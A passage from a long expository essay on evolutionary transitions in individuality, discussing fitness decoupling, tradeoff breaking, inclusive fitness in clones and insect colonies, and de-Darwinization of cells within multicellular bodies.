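- **Actual change:** long swimmers rise from 50% to 60% of the population, so Δz̄ = 0.1.
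- **Change without groups:** they would have fallen to 40%, so Cov(Ω, z)/w̄ = −0.1.
- **Effect of groups:** Cov(Δw, z)/w̄ = 0.2, which outweighs the disadvantage of swimming for longer.

(The Ω term matches the change among lone cells exactly only if average fitness is the same with and without groups, as it is here.)

In Shelton and Michod's model, the trait is how much a cell invests in growth. A cell that invests more multiplies faster but is more likely to die, so a lone cell does best with an intermediate amount. Large colonies protect their cells from death, which changes the best amount. As cells adapt to colonies, they become worse at living alone, so their counterfactual fitness falls. Shelton and Michod assume that only selection on groups can cause this fall, setting aside chance and genes that affect several traits. On that assumption, the fall measures how far a transition has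 progressed.

### What Michod meant by a fitness of zero

Part of the dispute is about how to read Michod's earlier work. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2011) and Bourrat (2015) took him to mean that the actual fitness of cells falls to zero by the end of a transition. They objected that cells inside a colony plainly survive and divide, though Godfrey-Smith accepted that Michod had not intended to deny this. Shelton and Michod reply that both critics misread a 2005 paper by Michod. They concede that Michod invited the misreading by not using the subjunctive and writing about the fitness cells have when he meant the fitness they would have alone.

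Two papers from 2006 use the missing subjunctive. Michod, Viossat and colleagues wrote that a cell with high fecundity and low viability "would have a low fitness by itself", and Michod used almost the same words in his paper on the covariance effect. But when describing the simulation in that paper, he wrote that "the fitness of individual cells within the group declines to near zero". The mathematics supports Shelton and Michod's reading, since the number that falls is a cell's own viability multiplied by its own fecundity. The critics' reading is understandable, because someone who saw only the simulation results would reasonably take "within the group" literally.

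Even that number includes the extra burden of reproducing in a large colony, which a lone cell would not face, so it is not quite a lone cell's fitness. Shelton and Michod acknowledge the problem, which they had discussed with a colleague in 2017.

The counterfactual reading also does not cover everything Michod has called a transfer. In his models with Denis Roze, cells either cooperate or defect, and cell fitness is the rate at which cells multiply inside the group. This within-collective fitness (f1) is actual, not counterfactual. It falls when a gene that sets aside a germ line spreads, while the fitness of the group rises. Shelton and Michod describe this as a separate sense of "transfer", so the term has referred to a fall in f1 in some models and a fall in f2 in others.

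### Why a hypothetical loss cannot drive a transition

Bourrat and colleagues object that a cell in a colony cannot transfer its counterfactual fitness, the fitness it would have alone, because it doesn't actually have that fitness. In his 2022 chapter *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, Michod concedes that "transfer" may wrongly suggest that total fitness stays the same. He still considers the word apt for altruism, which lowers the cell's fitness and raises the group's, though the group may gain much more or less than the cell loses.

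The metaphor can also lead researchers to assume that a tradeoff exists instead of testing for one. In their published reply to reviewers, Bourrat and colleagues point out that if fitness really moved from cells to collectives, every gain for the collective would require a loss for its cells.

Yeast can be used to test whether a fall in f2 contributes to a transition. When researchers selected yeast for sinking quickly, it evolved into clusters of elongated cells, a shape that lets more cells fit into a cluster. Lone yeast cells do better if they are round, so the change lowered f2. Bourrat and colleagues ask what would have happened if elongated cells had also been better at living alone. f2 would have risen, but the clusters would have evolved in the same way, because selection depended on how the cells did in clusters. Selection depends on whole-life-cycle fitness (F), whether f2 rises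 or falls.

The two often move in opposite directions because the ancestors of a collective had a long time to adapt to living alone, and the traits that work best in a collective are usually different. Most changes that suit collective life therefore make cells worse at living alone. This makes f2 useful for detecting tradeoffs and for guessing what the ancestors were like, and Bourrat and colleagues recommend it for both.

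Low counterfactual fitness can have a real effect if some cells leave the collective, because they then live alone and do badly. This may help to keep the collective together, but it would explain why a collective lasts once its cells have changed, not why they changed.

Measuring f2 is also difficult. Researchers could shake the culture so that collectives cannot form, or engineer mutants that cannot stick together, but they have not agreed on a method. The closest measurement in the *Pseudomonas* experiment was the growth rate of smooth cells, which did not change significantly. The best-known experimental case of decoupling therefore provides little support for the counterfactual version.

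### False positives and the choice of environment

Takacs, Doulcier and Bourrat (2023) argue in *From Fitness-Centered to Trait-Centered Explanations* that counterfactual fitness is not a reliable sign of a transition, which is a separate question from whether it causes one. They reconstruct the test in three steps: measure members' long-run fitness in the collective, estimate the fitness they would have alone, and infer a transition if they would be less fit alone. They give two cases that pass this test without producing a new individual.

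One case is a viscous population, in which organisms of the same species help their neighbours and rarely move far. Removing an organism from its neighbours lowers its fitness. But the population has no natural boundaries, so two observers could divide it into different "collectives" and both get a positive result.

The other case is the scaffolding model, in which late dispersal from separate patches of food favours slow-growing cells. These cells would do worse outside the patches, so the test is positive. But Takacs and colleagues consider the patches only temporary groupings, like the life in a tide pool.

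The case of the helpful neighbours is less damaging than it looks. Shelton and Michod claim that cells evolve traits that make them worse at living alone. Neighbours can help one another without any such change, and a lone organism may be as fit as it always was, so a researcher who tracked f2 over time would not mistake this for a transition. However, mutual help can also lead to dependence. A fig tree and the wasps that pollinate it have evolved so that neither can reproduce without the other, but biologists do not usually regard them as a single organism. Even a fall in f2 to zero is therefore not enough to show that a transition has occurred.

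Michod discussed the scaffolding model in his 2022 chapter, before Takacs and colleagues published their objection. He argued that any set of groups formed from varying cells will differ in fitness, and that the hard part is explaining how such groups become individuals. In his view, becoming an individual requires changes in development, such as a separate germ line, that give the group functions of its own. By that standard, the patches are at most a starting point. His answer is sensible, but it makes the germ line, rather than the fall in counterfactual fitness, the marker of a new individual.

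Takacs and colleagues also pose a dilemma about the environments in which researchers measure fitness. If long-run fitness is an average over every environment a cell might meet, including life alone, then each type of cell has only one long-run fitness, and there is nothing to compare it with. If living alone and living in a collective are separate environments, then a difference in fitness between them is unsurprising, since most organisms do better in some environments than in others, and it does not explain why a transition happened.

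Defenders of counterfactual fitness can accept the second option. A reviewer of the paper by Bourrat and colleagues had already done so, noting that the counterfactual account was never meant to compare fitness in a single environment. Its purpose is to compare fitness across two environments, because the difference indicates how much a cell depends on its collective. The first option seems mistaken because Bourrat and colleagues, who include Doulcier, define fitness relative to a given environment, and biologists need not include conditions that the cells no longer encounter. The dilemma shows only that a cell's dependence on its collective does not explain how that dependence arose.

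### Improving two traits at once

Bourrat and colleagues suggest looking for a different sign, which they call tradeoff breaking. If a lineage of collectives improves on both sides of a tradeoff, it has escaped a limit that constrained its single-celled ancestors.

Their model follows two traits of a collective, survival (s) and growth (b). In a strict tradeoff, b is always 1 − s. The researchers relax this by letting mutations change both traits, with a correlation of −0.9 between the two effects. If the effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, about 86% of mutations improve one trait and harm the other, 7% harm both, and 7% improve both.

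If mutations affect the two traits equally strongly, the average traits change at rates proportional to:

- Survival: Fₛ − 0.9F_b
- Growth: F_b − 0.9Fₛ

Here Fₛ is how much F rises for a small improvement in survival, and F_b is how much it rises for a small improvement in growth. Suppose the first collectives grow well but survive poorly, so that Fₛ = 3 and F_b = 1. Survival then changes at a rate of 2.1 and growth at −1.7. Growth declines, even though more growth would benefit the collective, because most mutations that improve survival reduce growth. This is the fast phase, in which F rises and f2 falls.

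The fast phase ends near the best compromise between the traits, where improving either would be equally valuable. If Fₛ and F_b are now both 2, survival and growth each improve at a rate of 0.2. In this slow phase, evolution depends on the uncommon mutations that help both traits or help one while barely harming the other. F continues to rise, but f2 no longer has to fall. A researcher would therefore see decoupling early in the transition and might see none later.

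Bourrat and colleagues add that the fast phase may be very short, or may not happen at all if mutations that break the tradeoff come first. Decoupling would then be easy to miss in a genuine transition.

### Cyanobacteria and two unusual bacterial lines

Bourrat and colleagues' main natural example is cyanobacteria. Many cyanobacteria both photosynthesize and fix nitrogen, which means converting nitrogen gas into ammonia. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which disables the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, so a cell cannot do both at once. The researchers combined published measurements of the two activities in five kinds of cyanobacteria.

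| Cyanobacterium | Form | How it separates the two activities | Sign of tradeoff breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cyanothece* and *Crocosphaera* | Single cells | Fixes nitrogen at night | No |
| *Plectonema* | Chain of similar cells | At different times | No |
| *Trichodesmium* | Chain of cells that look alike | In different cells at the same time | Yes |
| *Anabaena* | Chain with specialized nitrogen-fixing cells | In different cells at the same time | Yes |

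In the first three, nitrogen fixation fell as photosynthesis rose. In *Trichodesmium* and *Anabaena* the two rose together, and *Anabaena* did better at both. Living in a chain was evidently not enough to break the tradeoff, since *Plectonema* forms chains but still alternates between the two activities.

The comparison uses activity at particular times of day, a weakness that resembles the one Bourrat and colleagues found in studies of decoupling. A single-celled species that photosynthesizes by day and fixes nitrogen at night does both over 24 hours, so some of the chains' advantage could disappear if researchers compared totals for whole days. Each *Anabaena* cell also remains subject to the tradeoff, since only the chain as a whole can photosynthesize and fix nitrogen at the same time.

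In the experimental example, from *Pseudomonas*, most of the 14 evolved lines tested had improved at leaving offspring mats but had fewer cells per mat, while two had improved on both measures. Bourrat and colleagues attribute the improvement on both to the fast genetic switch that a faulty *mutS* gene made possible. They tentatively suggest that a higher mutation rate let these lines reach the slow phase sooner.

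Two lines out of 14 are weak evidence, because random variation between lines could put a few of them above the ancestors on both scores. Bourrat and colleagues say that biologists still need better statistical methods for identifying tradeoff breaking. The two scores also still cover different periods. This matters less here, because the scores can serve as two separate traits, but then neither measures a cell's fitness over the full cycle.

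### False positives for tradeoff breaking

The new marker produces false positives too. One reviewer imagined zebras that must divide their time between grazing and watching for predators. Zebras in a herd can do both better than a lone zebra can, and a mutation might make them switch tasks according to their position in the herd, but the herd would still not be an organism. Bourrat and colleagues answered that forming a herd does not itself break a tradeoff, and that no such mutation has occurred in zebras. This doesn't settle the matter, because the reviewer was asking what to conclude if such a mutation did occur.

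They conceded the general point, however, writing that tradeoff breaking is "not sufficient, but is probably necessary" for a transition. The published paper adds that tradeoff breaking is probably common in evolution, for example when animals acquire new body plans. Bourrat and colleagues therefore propose it as a marker only where collectives have already formed and persisted. This restriction makes the marker more useful, but biologists then need other grounds for thinking that a transition is under way.

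The scaffolded patches remain a problem even with this restriction. Bourrat and colleagues reanalysed that model and found that sterile helper cells break the tradeoff between growing slowly enough to last until dispersal and having enough cells to disperse. The patches then improve without a further fall in f2, but they still depend on the environment to keep them apart. Takacs and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the reanalysis, refused to count the simpler patches without helpers as individuals because of this dependence. A defender could say that sterile helpers are a step towards individuality, but the evidence for that step would be the division of labour, which a biologist could observe without identifying any tradeoff.

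A rise in both scores may also mean only that the ancestors had room to improve. In the version of the *Pseudomonas* experiment that purged cheats, line fitness and the number of cells per mat both rose, although the mats had no germ-like phase. To tell whether these lines had broken a tradeoff, researchers would need to know the best combinations of the two traits their ancestors could have reached. They cannot learn this by comparing two averages, but in an experiment they could look for these combinations by measuring many mutants of the ancestor.

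The claim that tradeoff breaking is necessary is supported by equally few cases. The two-trait model allows a collective to become well integrated while staying near the best compromise between survival and growth. Bourrat and colleagues suggest that the absence of tradeoff breaking could indicate an early stage of a transition, but testing this would require following several transitions from beginning to end.

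The two markers are also less opposed than the debate implies. Michod wrote in 2006 that specialization lets a group "break through the trade-off constraints that govern life as a single cell". A *Volvox* colony swims while its germ cells grow, and *Anabaena* fixes nitrogen while it photosynthesizes. Their individual cells cannot do both at once, and each collective does so using some cells that can never divide again. The same specialization thus gives the collective a new ability, which is the tradeoff breaking, and reduces what those cells could do alone, which counterfactual fitness measures.

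## Sterile cells and workers as relatives: the inclusive-fitness account

A *Volvox* somatic cell leaves no descendants, but germ cells that found new colonies pass on copies of its genes. All the cells in a colony descend from one cell, so the germ cells carry the same genes as the somatic cells, apart from new mutations. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton proposed inclusive fitness, a measure that counts an individual's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, with the effects on relatives weighted by how closely related they are. By this measure, a sterile cell has not necessarily given up any fitness.

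### Hamilton's rule in a clone and in a family

Relatedness (r), as *Multicellularity in animals* defines it, is the probability that two individuals share a gene through common descent. It is 1 between members of a clone and averages 0.5 between full siblings. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if

rb > c

Here b is the number of extra offspring that the helper's relatives produce, and c is the number of offspring the helper gives up.

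In the earlier example of ten cells, each helper loses one offspring but adds half an offspring to every cell's total, including its own. The helper loses half an offspring on balance, and the other nine cells gain 4.5 between them. Helping spreads if 4.5r > 0.5, where r is relatedness, so r must exceed 1/9. Relatedness in a clone is 1, well above this threshold, so helping spreads.

A new free-rider mutation is an exception. The neighbouring cells do not carry it, so the mutant is effectively unrelated to them at that gene. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, describes cancer this way, since the mutations that make a tumour grow are absent from the body's eggs and sperm.

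The rule also covers complete sterility. If a somatic cell gives up two offspring and its help lets the germ cells produce three more, rb is 3 and c is 2, so sterility spreads.

A worker insect raises siblings instead of offspring, so both sides of the rule need a weight:

(relatedness to siblings) × b > (relatedness to offspring) × c

If the queen mated with one male, a worker is related by 0.5 to both its siblings and its own offspring. In ants, bees and wasps, the figure for siblings is an average across equal numbers of sisters and brothers. Females develop from fertilized eggs and males from unfertilized ones, so a worker is related by 0.75 to her sisters and 0.25 to her brothers. A worker that gives up two offspring to raise three extra siblings therefore gains 1.5 (3 × 0.5) and loses 1 (2 × 0.5).

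Additional fathers make siblings less closely related. The table assumes that every male fathers an equal share of the queen's daughters.

| Helper | Relatedness to those it helps produce | Relatedness to its own offspring | Extra relatives needed for each offspring given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell in a clone | 1 | 1 | More than 1 |
| Worker, queen mated once | 0.5 | 0.5 | More than 1 |
| Worker, queen mated with two males | 0.375 | 0.5 | More than 1.33 |
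| Worker, queen mated with very many males | About 0.25 | 0.5 | About 2 |

### Why lifetime monogamy matters

A worker whose mother mated only once is, on average, as closely related to its siblings as to its own offspring. Relatedness therefore cancels out when comparing the value of raising siblings with that of raising offspring, as it does for a cell in a clone. Boomsma (2009) argues in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* that any lasting benefit of helping, however small, is then enough to favor eusociality, in which some individuals help to raise siblings instead of their own young. He adds that permanently sterile castes appear to have arisen only in families with lifetime monogamous parents.

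Monogamy has to last for life because the benefits of helping vary. Suppose a worker can raise 1.5 siblings for each offspring she gives up in a good year, but only 1.2 in a bad one. Helping is better in both years if the queen mated with one male, but breeding is better in the bad year if she mated with two. Fisher (2015) argues in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* that when the better option changes from year to year, selection preserves the helpers' ability to breed, which can stall a transition.

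In *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, Hughes and colleagues (2008) tested whether close kinship was a cause of social life or, as the biologist E. O. Wilson had proposed, a consequence of it. They combined data on how often queens mate in 267 species of ants, bees and wasps with the family tree of those species to infer how their ancestors had mated. In all eight eusocial lineages they studied, the ancestral queens most likely mated once. They also found that queens with more than two effective mates occur only in lineages whose workers can no longer mate.

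According to Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, Wilson objected that the study had no data on many lineages that never became eusocial. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* similarly argues that if most ancestral species mated once, the ancestors of eusocial species probably would have too, whether or not single mating helped them become eusocial. This objection largely doesn't apply to the finding about queens with several mates, because that finding compares eusocial species with one another. But it concerns what happened after workers had evolved, so it doesn't explain why they evolved.

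Mathematical models have also produced mixed results. One genetic model found no consistent effect of monogamy on worker sterility. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* (Davies and Gardner, 2018) revisited that model, allowing genes to have intermediate effects on sterility rather than only all-or-nothing ones, and concluded that monogamy does promote sterility. In the model in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, eusociality can evolve even if queens mate two or three times, provided each individual is productive enough. At the productivity observed in the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, however, eusociality could have spread only if queens mated once.

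Rees-Baylis and colleagues used a model to argue that mothers could favour the evolution of helpers among less related siblings by underfeeding their young. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, replied that their model described situations that have not occurred in nature. Single mating clearly makes it easier for sterility to evolve, but nobody has shown that it is required.

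### What happens when workers lay eggs

Many worker ants, bees and wasps can no longer mate but can still lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. If the queen mated once, a worker is related by 0.5 to her own sons, 0.375 to other workers' sons and 0.25 to the queen's sons (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*). Selection therefore favours workers that lay eggs, and relatedness alone does not favour workers that stop their sisters from laying.

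Multiple mating changes this. If ten males father equal shares of a queen's daughters, two workers are related by only 0.3 on average. A worker is then related by 0.15 to another worker's son but still by 0.25 to the queen's. She can raise her inclusive fitness by destroying her sisters' eggs, as long as the queen's sons take their place. This advantage appears when the queen has more than two mates. Biologists call this behaviour worker policing, and in honeybees it is so effective that selection favours workers that do not try to reproduce.

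Workers therefore evolve more easily under single mating, but once they have evolved, multiple mating makes them more likely to police one another. West and colleagues suggest that ants, bees and wasps may need both steps to complete a transition.

When workers lay eggs, the colony can suffer. Bourke describes workers whose prospect of having sons affects how much they work, and others that leave to lay eggs in different colonies. Unlike a *Volvox* cell with a broken *regA* gene, a worker that lays eggs need not be a mutant. Sometimes workers kill their own queen. Bourke points out that this has no equivalent in multicellular organisms, because the soma does not prematurely destroy the germ line against the germ line's interests.

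### Has a sterile member lost any fitness?

Michod assigns a *Volvox* somatic cell a fitness of zero. Doulcier and colleagues, following an argument by Bourrat, object that an organism's cells are clones and should therefore all have the same inclusive fitness. They compare the cells to a queen and a worker bee, which they think have equal inclusive fitness despite having different numbers of offspring. On this account, it makes no sense to call the queen more successful than the worker, or a liver cell fitter than a brain cell.

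This argument works well for clones. Neither somatic cells nor germ cells in *Volvox carteri* can evolve to replace the other, because each new colony inherits the instructions for making both. Bourke adds that the two cell types have no conflict of interest even over how the organism should trade off survival against reproduction, since the same balance is best for both.

The comparison with bees is less exact. A larva that becomes a worker may leave room for a sister to become a queen, but it would be related to that sister's offspring by 0.375 and to its own by 0.5. Adults can often control which larvae become queens, but a worker may still have had more to gain as a queen. West and colleagues report that this conflict leads 5–14% of individuals in *Melipona* bees to compete wastefully to become queens.

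Bourke identifies another conflict, over who replaces the queen. A worker that takes over gets offspring instead of siblings, and she is equally related to both. But the old queen gets grandchildren, related to her by only 0.25, instead of offspring, and the other workers get nieces and nephews instead of siblings. In a clone, all these relatednesses are 1. Bourke therefore thinks conflict may have affected the origin of insect colonies, even if their founders were monogamous, but played no part in the origin of multicellular organisms.

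Inclusive fitness counts only the difference that an individual makes, not everything its relatives produce. A somatic cell that gave up two offspring and helped no other cell would reduce its inclusive fitness, even though the germ cells would still pass on its genes. To avoid this loss, a sterile cell must help other cells enough to make up for the offspring it never has.

### Rival explanations or two ways of counting?

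Michod and Herron (2006), in *Cooperation and conflict during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, accept that kinship must have played a role in the first volvocine colonies. In a group of unrelated cells, nothing would stop a cell from spending all its resources on its own reproduction. But they still say that cooperation "exports fitness" from cells to the group.

Michod and Herron use the same costs and benefits as Hamilton's rule. When a somatic cell gives up two offspring and the germ cells produce three more, they would say that the cell has lost fitness and the group has gained it. Under Hamilton's rule, the gain also counts toward the cell's inclusive fitness, multiplied by the cell's relatedness to the germ cells. With a relatedness of 1, the cell's inclusive fitness rises by 3 − 2 = 1. The number of cells in the next generation is the same in both descriptions.

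Michod and Herron find Hamilton's approach less helpful for explaining how new individuals arise. They argue that dividing a behaviour's effects into direct and indirect ones "presumes that one knows what the individual is". Swimming contributes directly to the colony's reproduction if the colony is the individual, but it benefits relatives if the cell is. This is a good reason for biologists to specify which unit they are counting, but the calculation still works if they count cells throughout.

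Hamilton's rule adds a threshold that the language of transfer lacks. A loss to the cell and a gain to the group are not enough to determine whether helping will spread. In the group of ten cells, it spreads only if relatedness exceeds 1/9. Michod and Herron separately give a more general condition, that the benefits must go disproportionately to other cooperators. Kinship is one way to meet this condition, which also covers partners from different species, such as the ancestors of the eukaryotic cell.

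For the question of why soma evolves in a clone, then, the two accounts are different ways of counting. They disagree more seriously about what completes a transition. West and colleagues require two things:

- **Mutual dependence.** Members that could once reproduce independently can now do so only as part of the group.
- **Negligible conflict.** Whatever maximizes a member's inclusive fitness also maximizes the fitness of the group.

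Honeybee colonies meet both conditions for being a new kind of individual, since their members have little conflict and depend on one another. Social aphids also have little conflict, but their queens can breed without soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on one another but have too much conflict. The presence of sterile members does not determine whether a group is a new kind of individual. Some bacteria, for example, burst and die to release substances that reduce competition, without being part of such an individual.

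Michod and Herron agree that cooperation is not enough. In their view, a group becomes a true individual when its members specialize in different components of its fitness, because the group can then no longer be divided. Specialized members usually depend on one another, so such a group often meets the first condition of West and colleagues. Specialization does not guarantee the second, as *Melipona* shows.

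The second condition also reverses the usual account of decoupling. West and colleagues expect member fitness and group fitness to align during a transition, whereas Michod expects them to decouple. Both can be right about *Volvox*, because West and colleagues are referring to a member's inclusive fitness and Michod to the fitness a cell would have alone.

West and colleagues make a stronger claim than Hamilton's rule, under which a large enough benefit can make up for low relatedness. They argue that no benefit, however large, can do so for a transition, because members may agree to help and still be in conflict over who reproduces.

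### What relatedness does not explain

A colony of clones need not have sterile cells; *Gonium*, for example, has none. When relatedness is 1, Hamilton's rule favors sterility only if its benefit exceeds its cost, which depends on factors such as the shape of the tradeoff between survival and reproduction and how much weight the colony must keep afloat.

Clonality probably evolved before soma in these algae. Shelton and Michod point out that their single-celled relatives already grow large and then divide several times in a row. The daughter cells only had to stay together to form a clonal colony, so low conflict could have arisen without any separate adaptation. High relatedness could have made sterility easier to evolve later, but relatedness does not explain why some lineages evolved sterility and others did not.

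Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, looked for the effects of relatedness across 168 species. They classed 149 as clonal because the cells stay together after division. In the other 19, separate cells come together, so the groups may contain several clones.

| | Clonal compared with potentially non-clonal | P |
|---|---|---|
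| Types of cell | About 6 times as many | 0.0008 |
| Chance of having sterile cells | About twice as high | 0.02 |
| Share of sterile cells, in species that have them | About 3 times as high | 0.41 |
| Total number of cells | About 100 times as many | 0.27 |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance, despite their size, because multicellularity has evolved too few times to provide much statistical power. Nine of the 12 clonal lineages had become obligately multicellular, meaning they cannot complete their life cycle as single cells, while none of the five potentially non-clonal lineages had. The other three clonal lineages are further evidence that relatedness is not sufficient.

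The main analysis assumed that relatedness affects the other traits and does not itself evolve. When the researchers dropped both assumptions, the same three results remained significant: obligate multicellularity, the number of cell types and the presence of sterile cells. But they inferred relatedness from how groups form instead of measuring it, and relatedness can be as high as 0.98 in some groups they classed as potentially non-clonal.

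Starting from a single cell could also help a group coordinate its development. Fisher, Cornwallis and West do not regard this as a rival explanation, because it concerns how different cell types form, not why selection favours them. That distinction is reasonable, but we cannot tell from a correlation across species how much of the difference in cell types comes from easier coordination and how much from reduced conflict.

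*The evolution of multicellular complexity* (Fisher, Shik and Boomsma, 2020), a later analysis that built on these data, suggests that habitat matters too. It compared 139 species from 14 lineages that became multicellular independently. All eight lineages that became multicellular in water form clonal groups, and six of those eight are obligately multicellular. Of the six lineages that became multicellular on land, only two form clonal groups, and only the fungi are obligately multicellular. The biologist John Tyler Bonner, who had noticed the pattern earlier, suggested that water currents might explain it, since they would separate cells that did not stay together after dividing. On land, separate cells can form a group by moving towards one another.

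Every obligately multicellular lineage in this study is clonal, which supports the original finding. But all the lineages that originated in water are also clonal, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of relatedness from that of habitat. Relatedness also does not explain large differences among clonal organisms. Land plants and fungi are both clonal and obligately multicellular, yet plants have about ten times as many cell types.

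## De-Darwinization: how evolution among members is shut down

Close kinship keeps conflict low among the cells of a young body, but the cells do not stay identical. Godfrey-Smith (2009) estimates in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that a human cell makes about 1.8 copying errors each time it divides, because it copies six billion DNA letters with about three errors per ten billion. Two cells whose last common ancestor lived 40 divisions ago should therefore differ in about 144 places.

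A body is a population of cells that vary, multiply and pass on their differences, which is all natural selection needs. Yet most bodies survive for years without their cells evolving into something that destroys them. Godfrey-Smith attributes this to a process he calls de-Darwinization, in which multicellular organisms have weakened the conditions that let their cells evolve.

### More and less Darwinian populations

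Godfrey-Smith treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. In their reviews of his book, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) list five properties he uses to compare populations.

| Property | What happens when it is low |
|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity (H) | Copying errors destroy improvements faster than they accumulate |
| Abundance of variation (V) | Selection has little to choose between |
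| Competition over reproduction (α) | One member's success does not reduce another's |
| Smoothness of the link between traits and fitness (C) | No series of small improvements leads to a better design |
| Dependence of reproduction on intrinsic features (S) | Success depends on luck or location |

A population that scores highly on all five is a "paradigm" Darwinian population and can evolve complex adaptations. De-Darwinization is a move away from that state over evolutionary time.

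The last property is the most revealing for somatic cells. In *Volvox carteri*, a cell's size determines whether it becomes germ or soma. Only germ cells leave descendants, but this difference does not depend on the quality of the cells' genes, so selection cannot act on it.

Godfrey-Smith scores collectives separately, on how clearly they reproduce as units:

- **Bottleneck (B):** how far the collective narrows, ideally to one cell, at the start of each generation.
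- **Germ line (G):** how far reproduction is restricted to specialized members.
- **Integration (I):** how much the members depend on one another and work as a whole.

Humans start from a single cell (a bottleneck), have a separate germ line, and are well integrated. A buffalo herd that grows and splits in two scores low on all three features. An oak also starts from a single cell and is well integrated, but each of its branches produces its own pollen and ovules, so a mutation in a growing branch can reach the next generation, as a mutation in a human arm rarely can. When a collective gains a bottleneck and a germ line, its members usually lose some of their own capacity to evolve.

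### What each mechanism removes

| Mechanism | Main effect on evolution among cells |
|---|---|
| Single-cell bottleneck | Removes variation at the start of each generation |
| Early separation of the germ line | Stops the next generation from inheriting somatic mutations |
| Limits on cell division | Reduce the opportunity for mutation and competition |
| Programmed cell death | Removes variant cells before they multiply |
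| Suppression of rogue cells | Removes the advantage of being a variant |

Without a single-cell bottleneck, genetically different cells can persist together as a plant is propagated. Growers have propagated Pinot meunier, a champagne grape, from cuttings for hundreds of years. Each shoot tip has three layers of cells, and the outer layer carries a mutation that makes the plant smaller and its grapes ripen earlier. Every cutting contains all three layers, so new vines inherit the mixture. Godfrey-Smith points out that an outer-layer cell in a French vine is more closely related to the outer layer of a vine in New Zealand than to the cells just beneath it. A vine grown from seed would begin as one cell, without this mixture.

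A bottleneck also increases the differences between collectives. If the founding cell carries a mutation, so does the whole body, and selection among bodies can remove it.

A bottleneck cannot stop new mutations from arising as the body grows, but a germ line set aside early in development keeps most of them from reaching the next generation. If germ cells also divide less often than somatic cells, they have fewer chances to mutate.

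*V. carteri* goes further and stops its somatic cells from dividing. Michod, Nedelcu and Roze (2003), in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality*, argue that this solution secured the colony's individuality but limited what its descendants could evolve into. *V. carteri* has thousands of somatic cells, all of one type. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 959 somatic cells but more than 20 cell types, and some of its somatic cells keep dividing after it hatches. The argument is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence because worms and algae differ in so many other ways.

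Cell death and suppression act on variants that have already appeared. A damaged cell may destroy itself, or the immune system may kill it. Worker policing in honeybees has a similar effect, since a worker gains little from laying eggs that her sisters will eat. Suppression can also leave the variant in place. For example, cells silence transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, without deleting them.

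### A gene for a germ line

Richard Michod and Denis Roze modelled how such a mechanism could spread among groups of cells that each grow from a single cell. One gene makes cells either cooperate or defect, and defectors divide faster. Mutation can turn a cooperator into a defector but not the reverse. A second gene controls development. Its original version does nothing, while a new version sets aside a germ line that divides fewer times than the soma.

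In the example that Michod gives in his 2022 chapter, a cooperator divides 40 times while the group develops, and a defector divides 44 times. A cooperator has a 0.3% chance of mutating at each division. With the new gene, germ cells divide only five times. The group's output of offspring is proportional to

k(1 + 30f)

where k is the number of cells and f is the proportion that cooperate. (The few germ cells do no other work, but here there are only about 32 of them in a body of more than a trillion cells, so the cost is negligible.)

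The table shows one generation calculated from these values. Cell numbers are relative to the number in a group of cooperators in which no mutation occurs.

| Founding cell | Relative number of cells | Cooperators in the body | Output | Offspring of the founder's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 16 | 0% | 16 | 16 |
| Cooperator, no germ line | 1.5 | 59% | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| Cooperator, germ line | 1.5 | 59% | 28.1 | 27.6 |

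Without a germ line, a cooperator's group is much more productive than a defector's, but 41% of its offspring are defectors. Cooperators barely outbreed defectors and settle at about 6% of founding cells. With a germ line, only 2% of a cooperator's offspring are defectors, and cooperators rise to about 96%. This agrees with Michod's simulation, in which cooperation rose from almost nothing to more than 90%. The heritability of group fitness, or how well a group's fitness predicted that of its offspring, also rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1.

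The germ-line gene spreads because it keeps cooperators' descendants cooperative and is then inherited along with their success, not because it makes its carriers divide faster. As it spreads, average group output rises by about 65%. Founding cells are, on average, of types that divide about 8% more slowly, because cooperators have replaced defectors. The average group also contains over 80% fewer cells. Michod calls this fall in within-collective fitness (f1) a transfer.

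The model may understate what a group loses by setting aside a germ line. It treats a few well-provisioned germ cells as equivalent to many poorly provisioned ones, so a group loses nothing by having only 32. In a later version, Michod, Nedelcu and Roze also accounted for the work that the missing somatic cells would have done. Setting aside one of the first two cells would then remove half the body. Setting one aside at the 32-cell stage would remove only a thirty-second, but would leave more time for mutations. The best time to separate the germ line therefore fell between the first division and the last. In *V. carteri*, separation is complete after the ninth of about 12 divisions.

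Critics including Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr object that the original model takes the reproduction of groups for granted. Michod replies that groups differ in output at the start only because they contain different cells, and that the new gene then turns this into true group reproduction. His reply is only partly convincing, because the model's groups already grow from single cells that earlier groups released. The model can explain how group reproduction becomes more reliable, but not how that cycle began.

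### Cancer and the limits of the process

Cancer shows that de-Darwinization is incomplete. Tumour cells vary and pass on their mutations when they divide. Some multiply faster than others because of those mutations rather than their location. Competition among cells and the dependence of their reproductive success on intrinsic features, both low in healthy tissue, rise again.

Cells in a human body can evolve for decades, even with an early germ line. But the germ line keeps a tumour's mutations out of eggs and sperm, so whatever the tumour has evolved normally disappears when the body dies.

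*V. carteri* seems to have avoided this kind of cancer. Michod, Nedelcu and Roze report no mutants whose somatic cells simply keep dividing. Somatic cells that regain the ability to divide, as in *regA* mutants, also regain the ability to produce whole colonies.

Completely shutting down evolution among cells would also harm the body. The immune system depends on this evolution because some immune cells mutate rapidly, and those that best recognize an infection multiply. Competition between cells can also remove mutations that harm both the cell and the body. The most useful mechanisms would suppress only the variants that help the cell but harm the body.

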